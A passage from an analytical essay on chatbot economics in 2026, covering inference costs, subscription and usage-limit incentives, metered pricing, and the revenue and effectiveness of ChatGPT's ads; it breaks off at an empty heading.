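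But the company can choose which conversations get these extras. Someone who wants to chat about their day doesn't need a thousand tokens of reasoning before each reply, and Wani and colleagues recommend turning reasoning on only for tasks that benefit from it. On GPT-6 Luna, the ten plain exchanges would cost less than half a cent even without caching. Difficult questions may therefore stay expensive while idle conversation, which a company would prolong if it wanted to keep people talking, becomes very cheap.

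### What OpenAI spends on free users

Sacra projects that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, but doesn't give a separate amount for free ChatGPT. The projection may also be too low. It is 1.7 times the 2025 figure, whereas Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computing, which includes training, is tripling each year. If inference spending grew that fast too, it would reach about $25 billion. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that the Free and Go plans need "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment", which ads help to fund, but it doesn't give an amount.

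The estimate of $5 a year per free user comes from *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, a working paper that Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze released in October 2026. Rijo notes that it is a first version and still under review. Kaiser and Schulze used traffic and sales data from 1,898 online shops to study how much people buy after clicking on ChatGPT's ads. Those data don't cover OpenAI's computing costs, so the $5 estimate must rest on outside information about the company, and the paper's strong evidence on advertising doesn't confirm it.

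A rough check against OpenAI's total spending suggests the $5 estimate is reasonable. At that rate, about 1.1 billion nonpaying users would cost $5.5 billion a year, which is 39% of Sacra's projection for 2026, or 22% of the higher figure of $25 billion. Either share is believable, since free users make up most of the audience but paying customers send the most demanding requests.

At list prices, $5 would cover only about three quarters of the price of 1,600 short answers a year from GPT-6 Sol. The same number from GPT-6 Luna would cost only about 34 cents. If most free chat ran on a model that cheap, the $1 a year that OpenAI earns from ads per free user would already cover it. Images, voice, long conversations and hidden reasoning could bring the total back up to several dollars. The $5 estimate is therefore plausible as an order of magnitude, but an error of a few dollars either way would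 change the break-even date a great deal.

### What else the chips could do

These figures leave out the opportunity cost that Ben Thompson emphasizes, which is what a company could have earned by using the chips for paid work. A worked example shows how large it can be.

Suppose the eight-chip server, which costs about $23 an hour to own and run, produces 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour. That is enough for 90,000 free answers of 400 tokens each. At 0.1 cents of ad revenue per answer, OpenAI would take in $90 an hour, $67 more than the server costs. If businesses were willing to buy the same tokens at GPT-6 Sol's output price of $10 per million, OpenAI could take in $360 instead. Each free answer would then mean giving up 0.4 cents in sales, about 16 times the 0.025 cents that OpenAI spends to produce it.

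If better software doubles the server's output, the production cost of an answer halves. Free chat then brings in $180 an hour and paid work $720, so the company gives up even more by serving free users. Free chat becomes the better use of the server only when it earns more per token than paid work does. Ad revenue of 0.1 cents per 400-token answer comes to $2.50 per million tokens, compared with $10 for paid work. Either the price of paid work has to fall below $2.50, or ad revenue has to more than quadruple.

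The calculation depends on customers buying the extra tokens, and for now they seem willing to. Epoch's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, reports that demand still exceeds supply. Some of that demand comes from AI companies themselves. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions OpenAI's "soaring" internal spending on AI coding, which uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers.

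Chips are scarcer at some hours than at others. DeepSeek charges more at peak times, and OpenAI charges developers half price for work that can wait for a quiet period. A free conversation at four in the morning may displace only this cheaper work, or nothing at all. A company that wanted longer conversations could allow them when its chips would otherwise be idle.

If the supply of chips exceeded demand, the opportunity cost would disappear at all hours. An extra message would then cost only what it takes to run hardware the company already owns. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate, so the owner has spent most of the money before anyone sends a message. If chips were sitting idle, even a long, aimless conversation with one or two ads could earn more than it added to running costs.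 A slump in business demand could therefore make free conversations profitable within months, even if neither chips nor models improved.

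## Subscriptions: why heavy users can cost money, and what changes when they do not

A subscriber pays the same flat fee regardless of use, but every reply adds to the company's costs. In any one month, the company's profit from a subscriber is therefore the fee minus the total cost of the replies. Leaving aside ads and the value of data, the company earns the most that month from a subscriber who pays but never opens the app.

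At October 2026 list prices, the $20 monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus would buy about 4,800 short answers from GPT-6 Sol, or roughly 160 a day. Hardly anyone asks that many questions. But if the model produces 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each answer, the fee covers only about 47 answers a day. With GPT-6 Astra, it covers about 32 a day even without reasoning. An office worker who uses a chatbot all day could exceed either number. OpenAI's costs are probably below its list prices, so the real thresholds should be higher.

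### What gym members pay for staying at home

Gyms are the classic example of a business that profits from absent customers. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although the clubs sold a ten-visit pass for $100. Four in five of these members would have saved money by paying per visit. On average, they lost about $600 per membership, out of roughly $1,400 paid.

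Members seem to have expected to go more often than they did. The 48 California gym users DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed predicted 9.5 visits a month, more than twice the average in the club records. Members were also slow to leave. On average, monthly members kept their contracts for 2.31 full months after their last visit, paying $187 in fees, and a fifth kept them for at least four months.

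The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because going to the gym takes effort, while opening a chatbot takes almost none. The study's preferred explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control, so chatbot subscribers have less reason to misjudge how often they will use the product. But slow cancellation requires only automatic renewal, which ChatGPT's monthly plans have. If Plus subscribers took as long to cancel as the gym members did, OpenAI would collect about $46 from each after their last message.

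### Why companies still want subscribers to come back

The same gyms also sold an annual contract, which expired after twelve months unless the member signed up again. Its members went 4.36 times a month in the first year. Those who renewed went 5.98 times a month in the second year, largely because people who rarely went had dropped out. On the monthly contract, which renewed by default, attendance among the remaining members fell from 4.36 visits a month in the first six months to 3.63 in the next six. Gyms therefore profit from idle members only until something prompts those members to decide whether to keep paying.

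Chatbot companies have a lot to lose from that decision. Recon Analytics (2026), a consultancy that surveys tens of thousands of American AI users every month, found that 71% of ChatGPT's paying users and 74% of Claude's are still subscribed after six months. If subscribers leave at a steady rate, ChatGPT loses about 5.5% of them each month. The average subscriber then stays for 18 months and pays $360 on a $20 monthly plan, nearly eight times the $46 from someone who has stopped using the product and forgotten to cancel.

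High retention doesn't always mean that people use or like a product. Recon Analytics also reports 92% retention for Microsoft's Copilot and explains that most of its paying users get their licenses through an employer and can't cancel them. When individuals pay for their own subscriptions, a company has good reason to keep the chatbot worth opening. Reminding someone who hasn't opened it for months is riskier, because the reminder may prompt them to cancel.

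### Nick Turley's argument about incentives

In August 2025 Nick Turley, who was running ChatGPT, argued that OpenAI's business model protected users from the problems of social media. ChatGPT had no ads at the time. He told Alex Heath (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*) that OpenAI had no real reason to want people to spend as much time as possible in ChatGPT. People could use it for free and subscribe if they liked it. He said that helping people with their long-term goals often meant they spent less time there, and pointed to new notifications that nudge extreme users to take a break.

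He applied the same reasoning to sycophancy in a podcast that month. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), an unofficial summary of the episode, he argued that a subscription company has no reason to have its model flatter users, because it doesn't benefit from the time they spend with it.

Turley's argument is strong on time spent. A subscriber who talks for three hours pays no more than one who talks for three minutes, but costs OpenAI much more to serve. By his own account, though, people subscribe if they like the product, which gives OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT likable. Many people like flattery, and a flattering reply need not be longer than an honest one, so computing costs don't discourage it. In the formula, flattery raises V·r and leaves c unchanged.

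The return of GPT-4o shows how users' attachment to a model can support subscriptions even if nobody planned it. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users wrote on Reddit that they had lost their only friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, but only for Plus subscribers, so people who missed it had to pay to talk to it. Turley told Heath that usage was growing well anyway, and that OpenAI was bringing the model back to serve its most committed users. He also said that being someone's best friend "doesn't feel like the type of thing that I wanted to build".

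Subscription renewals give OpenAI a reason to want frequent visits, and the company has used return rates as a target. But it may worry less about losing users for a while if it expects them to return. According to the page for *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky's podcast interview with Turley, people who leave ChatGPT often come back months later and use it more than before.

### Turning heavy free users into subscribers

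Turley also told Heath that he saw ChatGPT's free users as "a funnel", meaning people who might later pay. This gives OpenAI another reason to care how much people use ChatGPT, because heavy users are more willing to pay. Recon Analytics asked nearly 25,000 free ChatGPT users what they would pay. Those who used it several times a day named $11.80 a month on average, against $4.92 for those who used it a few times a month. Of the heavy users, 18% said they would never pay, compared with 38% of the casual ones. Income doesn't explain the gap, which was even wider in households earning over $100,000.

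Suppose a heavy free user sends 600 messages a month and each costs the company half a cent to serve, for a total of $3. If a new subscriber is worth $250 in future profit, spending the $3 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a subscription by at least one in 83. If computing cost a tenth as much, one in 830 would be enough. On these figures, a company could profitably encourage free use that almost never leads to a subscription.

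This assumes that using a chatbot more makes people willing to pay for it. The survey can't show that, since people with a real need for a chatbot, such as a job that requires spreadsheets, would both use it heavily and value it highly. Longer conversations wouldn't give a casual user that need. People's survey answers about what they would pay are also a poor guide to what they will pay, and the sample isn't typical of ChatGPT's users worldwide. About 23% of the ChatGPT users in Recon's data pay, compared with roughly 8% in OpenAI's own figures.

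Usage limits can also sell subscriptions. A free user who reaches a limit halfway through a task has an immediate reason to upgrade, while a user with no limit may not see what the paid plan would add. Message caps were for years the main difference between free and paid ChatGPT, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Is Removing ChatGPT's Text Limits Next Week* (2026). While such caps are in place, the company wants people to use the free product enough to depend on it and then reach the cap.

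### How companies ration use

OpenAI introduced its $20 plan in early 2023 because it couldn't keep the site running and, as Turley told Heath, "just needed a way of turning away demand." In a podcast passage quoted by Willison (2025), Turley recalled having "this kind of panic attack" about pricing, then posting a Google form to OpenAI's Discord server. The form used the four standard questions of a Van Westendorp survey, which asks at what price a product would seem too expensive, expensive, a bargain, or so cheap that the buyer would doubt its quality. The survey measures what customers will accept and doesn't account for what the product costs to supply. OpenAI considered charging slightly more, and many competitors later copied the $20 price.

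A subscription fee keeps out people who don't value the service enough to pay it, but it doesn't limit how much subscribers use the service. OpenAI's $200-per-month Pro plan lost money, and Sam Altman said people used it "much more than we expected", according to *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). OpenAI had underestimated how much its customers would use the plan, whereas the gym's customers had overestimated their own use. A plan that costs ten times the usual price and promises very high limits will mostly attract people who intend to use it heavily.

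Anthropic had the same trouble with its programming tool, Claude Code, which can work for hours without anyone typing. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits for subscribers, on top of caps that reset every five hours. It expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic said some had been running the tool around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. Even at $20,000, covering that usage would have taken the customer's own $200 and the full fees of 99 others on the same plan who used nothing.

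Companies can also control costs by routing, where software chooses the model for each message. An easy question goes to a small, cheap model and a hard one to a model that reasons at length. OpenAI introduced a router in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Turley told Heath that cost was not the reason for moving everyone to GPT-5, and that choosing between models confused most people. Routing can raise costs if it sends people to a better model than they would have chosen. Altman said that month that the share of users using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

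OpenAI's Go plan costs less than Plus and leaves the most expensive models to higher plans. OpenAI first sold it in India in August 2025 for less than $5 a month. Its US price is $8, below the $11.80 that heavy free users told Recon they would pay on average. Many of these users would refuse to pay $20 for Plus, so Go lets OpenAI earn something from them. In August 2026, OpenAI lifted the cap on text messages for both free and Go accounts, according to Gizchina. Free users then no longer needed Go to send more text messages, although it still offered more uploads and images.

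### Where limits stood in late 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI had loosened its limits on ordinary chat but was still adjusting those on expensive work every few weeks. After releasing GPT-5.6 that summer, it removed the five-hour limits on Codex and ChatGPT Work. It restored them for Plus subscribers on August 25, saying it had to manage its computing resources (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). OpenAI had just given free users unlimited text.

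In September OpenAI launched the $500 Pro plan and announced that from the end of October the $200 plan would include half as much Codex and Work as before, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*. OpenAI explained the lower allowance by its "increasingly efficient models". In other words, a task now needed less computing, and OpenAI planned to keep the saving instead of letting subscribers do more. Cheaper computing had made more generous limits possible, but OpenAI granted them only after subscribers complained. On October 29 it dropped the cut and doubled the limits on all Pro plans, according to McNeal (2026) in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. For the $200 plan, the doubling only offset the planned halving.

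A month later OpenAI corrected a mistake in how it had metered GPT-6.2, and paying users began reaching their limits up to 40% faster (Barlow, *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, 2026). If a task now counts for 1.4 times as much, the same allowance covers about 71% as much work. The monthly price stayed the same, so the effective price of each task rose.

From December, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have a single allowance covering ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI counts tokens instead of messages. Keverenge (2026) notes in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that hours of programming can now leave a subscriber with less room for deep research in ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large the allowance is. On December 1, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported one Reddit user's complaint of having used a quarter of a five-hour allowance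 in seven minutes, though a demanding task could explain that.

Under the new system, chats in Instant, ChatGPT's fast mode for everyday questions, don't draw on a subscriber's allowance, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Light conversation now costs too little for OpenAI to count, which fits the cost argument well.

### When heavy use becomes cheap

At GPT-6 Luna's list price, a $20 monthly fee would cover about 95,000 short answers, or more than 3,000 a day, which is more than anyone could read. If a plan's everyday chat runs on such a model, even the subscriber who chats most is profitable, and the company's earnings depend mostly on how long each subscriber stays.

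The next table shows the effect for three imaginary subscribers on a $20 plan. The 18-month figure comes from the estimate for ChatGPT, and the other figures are invented. Total profit is the fee minus the cost of replies, added up until the subscriber cancels.

| Messages per month | Months before canceling | Total profit at 1 cent a message | Total profit at 0.1 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | $158 | $160 |
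| 600 | 18 | $252 | $349 |
| 3,000 | 24 | −$240 | $408 |

If each message costs the company 1 cent, its most valuable subscriber is someone who comes regularly but doesn't stay too long. Once that cost falls to 0.1 cents, the heaviest user becomes the most valuable, even though the fee is the same and there are no ads.

Streaming video works much like the last column. Netflix pays for a series once, and sending another episode to a subscriber costs it very little. It has told shareholders that people who watch more stay longer and are more likely to recommend the service. Turley mentioned Netflix to Heath as a model of how far subscriptions could grow, and Heath replied that Netflix also has ads. Netflix's earlier history fits Turley's argument less well, because it began playing the next episode automatically in 2012, ten years before it sold any advertising. It relied on subscriptions alone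 then and paid almost nothing for an extra hour of viewing, but it still found it worthwhile to make stopping harder.

But viewing hours that predict renewal don't necessarily cause it, and the same is true of messages. Suppose the person who sends 3,000 messages a month stays longer because their job depends on the chatbot. If the company stretched the 600-message user's conversations to 3,000 messages without making them more useful, that user would still leave after 18 months. Even at 0.1 cents a message, total profit from that user would fall from $349 to $306. The company gains only if the additional messages make people want to stay.

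A flat-rate plan with very cheap computing is more likely to reward long sessions when subscribers are paying for the conversation itself. People who watch more television are usually enjoying the service, whereas someone with a tax question would rather have one good reply than ten. A subscriber who chats for companionship may be closer to the television viewer.

### Metered pricing

Under metered pricing, a company earns more when customers use more, as long as it charges more than the computing costs. Suppose it sells an answer for 1 cent and spends half a cent producing it. If its costs fall tenfold and competition forces its price down by the same factor, each answer still makes a profit, but the company has to sell ten times as many to earn as much as before. Cheaper computing can therefore strengthen the company's existing incentive to sell more tokens.

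Whether this rewards useful work or padding depends on what the customer can see. If two models can fix the same software bug at $10 per million output tokens, but one uses 100,000 tokens and the other 200,000, the bills are $1 and $2. The second model brings in twice as much from this job, but a customer who compares the bills will give the next job to the first. Businesses that spend heavily on AI have good reason to compare bills, and developers do compete on them. GPT-5.2 needed about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini for the same score on a mathematics test, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of selling padding.

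Customers are in a weaker position when the extra tokens are hidden. They pay for reasoning that they often can't read in full, so they may not be able to tell whether a long chain of reasoning was necessary or repetitive. The ChatGPT subscribers in TechRadar's report similarly complained that they had no clear way to tell how much work a token would do. Charging per completed task would remove the incentive to pad the reasoning, but the customer and the company would have to agree on what counts as completed.

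Plans like ChatGPT Plus now combine a flat fee with paid extra use. As long as a subscriber stays within the allowance, a wordy answer costs OpenAI money and brings in no revenue. It also uses up the allowance faster, and a subscriber who runs out can buy credits for some features or move to a more expensive plan. OpenAI could therefore gain from padding in Codex or deep research, at the risk of annoying customers who watch their allowance closely. Instant chat doesn't use up the allowance, so longer everyday conversations can't lead to credit sales or upgrades in this way.

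## Advertising: when another conversation pays for itself

Ads let OpenAI earn money from the conversation itself, which a flat fee doesn't. If ads bring in more per message than the reply costs to generate, the company gains from every further exchange, much as a social media company gains from every further minute of scrolling. Whether ChatGPT's ads work this way depends on which messages carry them and what advertisers pay for.

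### How an ad gets into a conversation

OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. Each ad is a labeled card below the answer. According to OpenAI, advertisers can't influence the answers or read the conversations, and they receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users if they say they are under 18 or it predicts that they are. It also keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

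OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, matches ads to it and runs the auction among advertisers. In most of Europe, OpenAI started with less information. beBOLD Digital's *ChatGPT Ads Expand Across Europe as Publisher Crawl Controls Face Limits* lists the current conversation, general location, device type, the advertiser's page and the bids, but no past chats or stored memories.

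The ad matches the user's question rather than ChatGPT's answer. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) found in tests that the answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the company advertising below it. This is awkward for the advertiser, but it supports OpenAI's statement that it keeps ads and answers separate.

The auction is second-price and weighted by relevance, according to mrktcorrect's *ChatGPT Ads Manager, the 2026 advertiser guide to OpenAI's new platform* (2026). In the usual version, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, so a well-matched ad can beat a higher bid, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a hotel chain bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.8, and a car maker bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3. The hotel chain wins by 2.4 to 1.5 and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.8, or about $1.88 per click, instead of the $3 it bid.

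Advertisers can pay per click or per thousand views. When OpenAI opened its self-service system to US businesses in May 2026, mrktcorrect's guide listed typical starting bids of $3 to $5 a click. The price of a thousand views reportedly began at $60 and had fallen to between $15 and $40 by the time ads reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Keyword. At those lower prices, one view earns 1.5 to 4 cents, several times the half a cent that a reply cost in the earlier worked example, so OpenAI already profits from a message with an ad.

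Only OpenAI knows how often ads appear in ordinary ChatGPT use, and outside estimates differ widely. *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Adthena, which tracks search advertising, found ads on 4.47% of US queries between March and May 2026. Answers with ads carried 1.06 on average, compared with 3.53 on Google's AI surfaces. Wired asked ChatGPT 500 questions and saw ads after about 20% of those that began a new conversation, according to LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026). Writesonic (2026), which sells marketing software, saw almost none in its automated checks until May 26, when the US rate jumped to 47.7%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questions testers asked, since questions about products draw more ads than requests for help with an essay.

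### Fewer ads in exchange for fewer messages

Free users who dislike ads can pay for Plus, or stay on the Free plan and turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. The second option is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI weighs the cost of messages against the revenue they bring in, because a company that valued conversation for its own sake would have no reason to give people fewer messages for turning ads off.

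In the earlier example, a user's 1,000 messages cost OpenAI $5 a year and ads earn back $1, for a loss of $4. If the user turns ads off, OpenAI can keep its loss at $4 by allowing only 800 messages. If ads earned $3 instead, the loss with ads would be $2, and OpenAI could allow only 400 messages without ads to match it. So as ads become more valuable, a company that sets allowances this way will give fewer messages to users who turn ads off. Once ads cover the whole cost, any allowance without ads leaves the company worse off.

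OpenAI doesn't disclose how it sets the actual allowance. It is also unclear how much the trade still matters for text, now that OpenAI has lifted its general limit on free text messages. If people without ads still have a cap, it is a bigger disadvantage than it was in February, when everyone on the Free plan had one.

### From "last resort" to a $3 billion pace

Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024 and worried that it could damage users' trust. By January 2026, he was saying that many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it and that he hoped ads could make this work. Both remarks are recounted in Fastline Marketing Group (2026). According to *Artificial Influence* (Burch, 2026), OpenAI announced its advertising plan on January 16 and began showing ads in the US on February 9.

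Within six weeks, the US pilot had more than 600 advertisers and annualized revenue of over $100 million, according to a Reuters report cited in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Canada, Australia, and New Zealand* (2026). Annualized revenue, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace. On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the run rate had reached $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. By September 24, businesses in 63 listed countries could buy ads, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026).

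In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the annual rate of ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the higher figure may not last. The $2 billion rate is a safer guide to ad revenue in an ordinary month.

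Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. They made up 4% to 6% of the company's annualized revenue at the end of November, which was about $50 billion according to EconoTimes. If ad revenue grew steadily between the reported figures and holds at an annualized $3 billion through December, it will total about $0.9 billion for 2026, less than 3% of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected.

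OpenAI projects $102 billion in ad revenue for 2030, or about $40 per free user, according to *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026). Those figures imply about 2.5 billion free users, more than twice ChatGPT's entire audience today. To reach the projected total from the Cyber Monday rate, ad revenue would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year for four years. OpenAI would need many more users and far more money from each.

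### What an ad is worth to a shop

Kaiser and Schulze's working paper, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, is the best public evidence on whether advertisers get their money's worth. It also examines whether ads changed the unpaid referrals ChatGPT sends to shops.

The researchers used the fact that OpenAI introduced ads in one group of countries after another. According to Rijo, ads started in the US on February 9; in Australia, Canada and New Zealand on April 16; in the UK on June 4; in Japan and South Korea on June 19; and in Brazil and Mexico in the first week of August. The European Union had no ads until August 24, two days after the data end, so its 27 countries could serve as a control group. The data run for 60 weeks from June 29, 2025, and cover nearly 10 billion visits to 1,898 online shops with about $16 billion in annual sales. Grips Intelligence, a market research company, provided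 the data for free.

Kaiser and Schulze calculated the ratio of unpaid visits from ChatGPT to unpaid visits from Google search each week for the same shop, country and type of device. A sale or a national holiday affects both kinds of visit, so it cancels out. They then checked whether the ratio changed when ads arrived in a country, relative to the EU. Simply comparing visits before and after the ads would have been misleading, because shops have good and bad months and ChatGPT's audience was growing anyway. Their statistical method, the Sun-Abraham estimator, excludes countries that already have ads from the controls for countries that get them later.

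The study found that unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops fell by about 6 to 8% after ads arrived. The visitors who still came were as likely to buy as before. Some people may have clicked the ad instead of a link in the answer, which wouldn't hurt OpenAI. Others may have trusted the recommendations less or used ChatGPT less for shopping, which would matter more for retention. The study measures visits to shops, not conversations, so it can't show which of these happened. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them.

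The comparison of paid visits uses a smaller group of 387 websites, 102 of which had complete revenue data. Most of the results in the table come from the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, where Schulze works.

| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Visits that end in a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per dollar spent on ads | $0.52 | $3.40 |

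The $0.52 is $0.89 divided by the known price of $1.72 a click. The researchers estimated that a click is worth $0.26 by dividing $0.89 by Google's 3.40. The average order appears to be about $240 from ChatGPT ads and $209 from Google's, based on revenue per visit divided by the share of visits that end in a purchase. ChatGPT buyers spend at least as much as Google's, but there are far fewer of them.

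Before the ads, 2.21% of visits from ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations ended in a purchase, six times the rate for paid ads. Von Hoffman also cites Adobe Analytics, which found that visitors sent to US retail sites by AI services in September brought in 83% more revenue per visit than other visitors. So people do go to ChatGPT ready to buy. One likely explanation for the ads' lower rate is that those readiest to buy follow a link in the answer, while the card underneath gets the attention of people who are still browsing.

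Of the study's 102 advertisers, 82% recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads, but this may reflect small trial campaigns more than the ads' performance. At a purchase rate of 0.37%, an advertiser needs about 270 clicks to expect one sale. With 54 clicks, it has an 82% chance of selling nothing, even if its ads perform at the average rate. The $1.72 price per click also comes from a single account, and an advertiser who pays more would do even worse than the table shows. On the other hand, revenue per visit omits purchases by customers who see an ad and go directly to the shop's website days later.

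Advertisers were unhappy before the study appeared. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about poor results a few days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion. Yet the number of advertisers kept rising, from about 20,000 at the end of August to roughly 60,000 by early October, according to a New Street Research estimate that von Hoffman cites. Many of them were probably trying the ads for the first time, so their spending reflects curiosity more than satisfaction with the results.

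### Four ways to close the gap

Ads bring in $1 a year per free user, while computing costs $5. This gap can narrow in four ways: replies get cheaper, more messages carry ads, each ad earns more, or people send more messages. The table applies each change separately to a user who sends 1,000 messages a year. In the starting case, 4% of messages carry an ad, and each ad earns 2.5 cents, in the middle of the reported price range.

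| Change | Ad revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.00 | $5.00 | −$4.00 |
| Replies cost a fifth as much | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 20% of messages carry an ad | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Each ad earns 12.5 cents | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| The user sends 2,000 messages | $2.00 | $10.00 | −$8.00 |
| Replies cost a tenth as much | $1.00 | $0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Replies cost a tenth as much and the user sends 2,000 messages | $2.00 | $1.00 | +$1.00 |

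More conversation, which is engagement in the ordinary sense, is the only one of the four changes that widens the gap, because the average message still loses money. OpenAI first has to make the average message profitable through one of the other three changes.

Ad revenue has grown faster than the $1 figure suggests. A run rate of $2 billion spread over roughly 1.1 billion nonpaying users is about $1.80 each, though the figure per free user is a little lower because Go subscribers also see ads. At that level, costs need to fall by a factor of only 2.75 for ads to cover them, which would take less than five months at Epoch AI's 13-fold annual rate or about eight months at the slower 4.7-fold rate. At the Cyber Monday pace, costs need to fall by less than half.

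Showing more ads is probably the easiest change for OpenAI to make. If Wired's 20% applied to all free messages and ad prices stayed the same, advertising would already cover the $5. Among answers that carry ads, those on Google's AI surfaces have more than three times as many as OpenAI's. But showing more ads would lower prices, because OpenAI would have to sell the extra space to advertisers who had declined to buy at the old price, or place ads under answers where they fit less well.

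Users may tolerate more ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes that most people will put up with ads to keep free access, though its panelists were sensitive to anything that blurred the line between help and paid promotion. In the Adblock Plus survey, 17% of respondents described ads in AI assistants as annoying or intrusive, while 9% thought them a fair exchange for a free product. People's stated opinions are a weak predictor of whether they will leave, and no public study has yet measured how ads affect the number of messages people send.

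Earning more from each ad will be harder if Kaiser and Schulze are right about what a click is worth. At 2.5 cents a view and $1.72 a click, about one view in 69 leads to a click. If a click brought in $0.26 instead, the same view would earn less than 0.4 cents. Even an ad below every answer would then not cover replies that cost half a cent each.

Von Hoffman argues that more advertisers and more clicks won't close the gap unless each click becomes much more valuable. This seems wrong in the short run, because OpenAI's revenue depends on what advertisers pay, and tens of thousands of companies testing a new product can overpay for quite a while. The run rate doubled between August and the holidays with no public evidence that the ads had started to work better. The argument is stronger in the long run, because a shop that gets back 52 cents in sales for every dollar it spends on ads will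 eventually stop advertising.

OpenAI has been trying to make its ads more effective. Headlines collected in Search Engine Roundtable's *Other Search Engines* show it preparing campaigns optimized for conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) for June 2026, along with placements that several advertisers share. It could also put ads inside the answers, where people already follow unpaid links. Schulze thinks this might make the ads more effective but could undermine trust in the recommendations. According to the study's fact sheet, ChatGPT's ads don't pay, and fixing them could drive its users away.

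### Paying for intent or for attention

Critics usually expect advertising to turn chatbots into something like social media. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) argues that AI companies now want to make money from people's attention, as social media companies do. dfewer's *Advertising Will Change AI* warns that ads bring in a second customer with more money than the first, and that developers will start putting advertisers' needs ahead of users'. These claims differ because a company can serve advertisers well without keeping anyone online for longer.

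Search advertisers pay to reach people who have just shown what they want to buy. When someone types "hotel in Lisbon in May", a hotel will pay to appear at that moment. The search engine earns its money when the person clicks the ad and leaves. Another hour of searching about Portuguese history might bring in nothing.

Someone scrolling a social media feed hasn't asked for anything, so advertisers pay for the attention of people who might be interested. The platform's revenue rises roughly with the time people spend on the feed.

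The next table compares these two kinds of advertising in a chatbot, with invented figures in cents. One user asks five questions about hotels, and another spends an evening on 50 messages of small talk. With search-style ads, the hotel conversation carries two ads at 2.5 cents each, and the small talk carries none. With feed-style ads, every fifth message carries a 1-cent ad whatever the topic.

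| Conversation | Type of ad | Profit if a reply costs 0.5 | Profit if a reply costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, 5 messages | Search-style | +2.5 | +4.75 |
| Small talk, 50 messages | Search-style | −25 | −2.5 |
| Hotels, 5 messages | Feed-style | −1.5 | +0.75 |
| Small talk, 50 messages | Feed-style | −15 | +7.5 |

Small talk without ads loses money at either computing cost, like the messages without ads in the earlier example. At the higher cost, it isn't profitable even with feed-style ads. The long evening of small talk becomes the most profitable conversation in the table only when computing is cheap and the chatbot carries feed-style ads. The warning that falling costs will make chatbots compete for attention therefore also depends on the assumption that they will carry this kind of ad.

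Small talk could still help a company that sells search-style ads if it makes people turn to the chatbot when they want to buy something. Someone who chats with ChatGPT every night may well ask it about a new mattress instead of asking Google. One click at $1.72 would pay for 344 replies at half a cent each, or 3,440 if each reply cost a tenth as much. In the earlier formula, this effect is part of V·r, not a.

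### What ChatGPT's ads resemble

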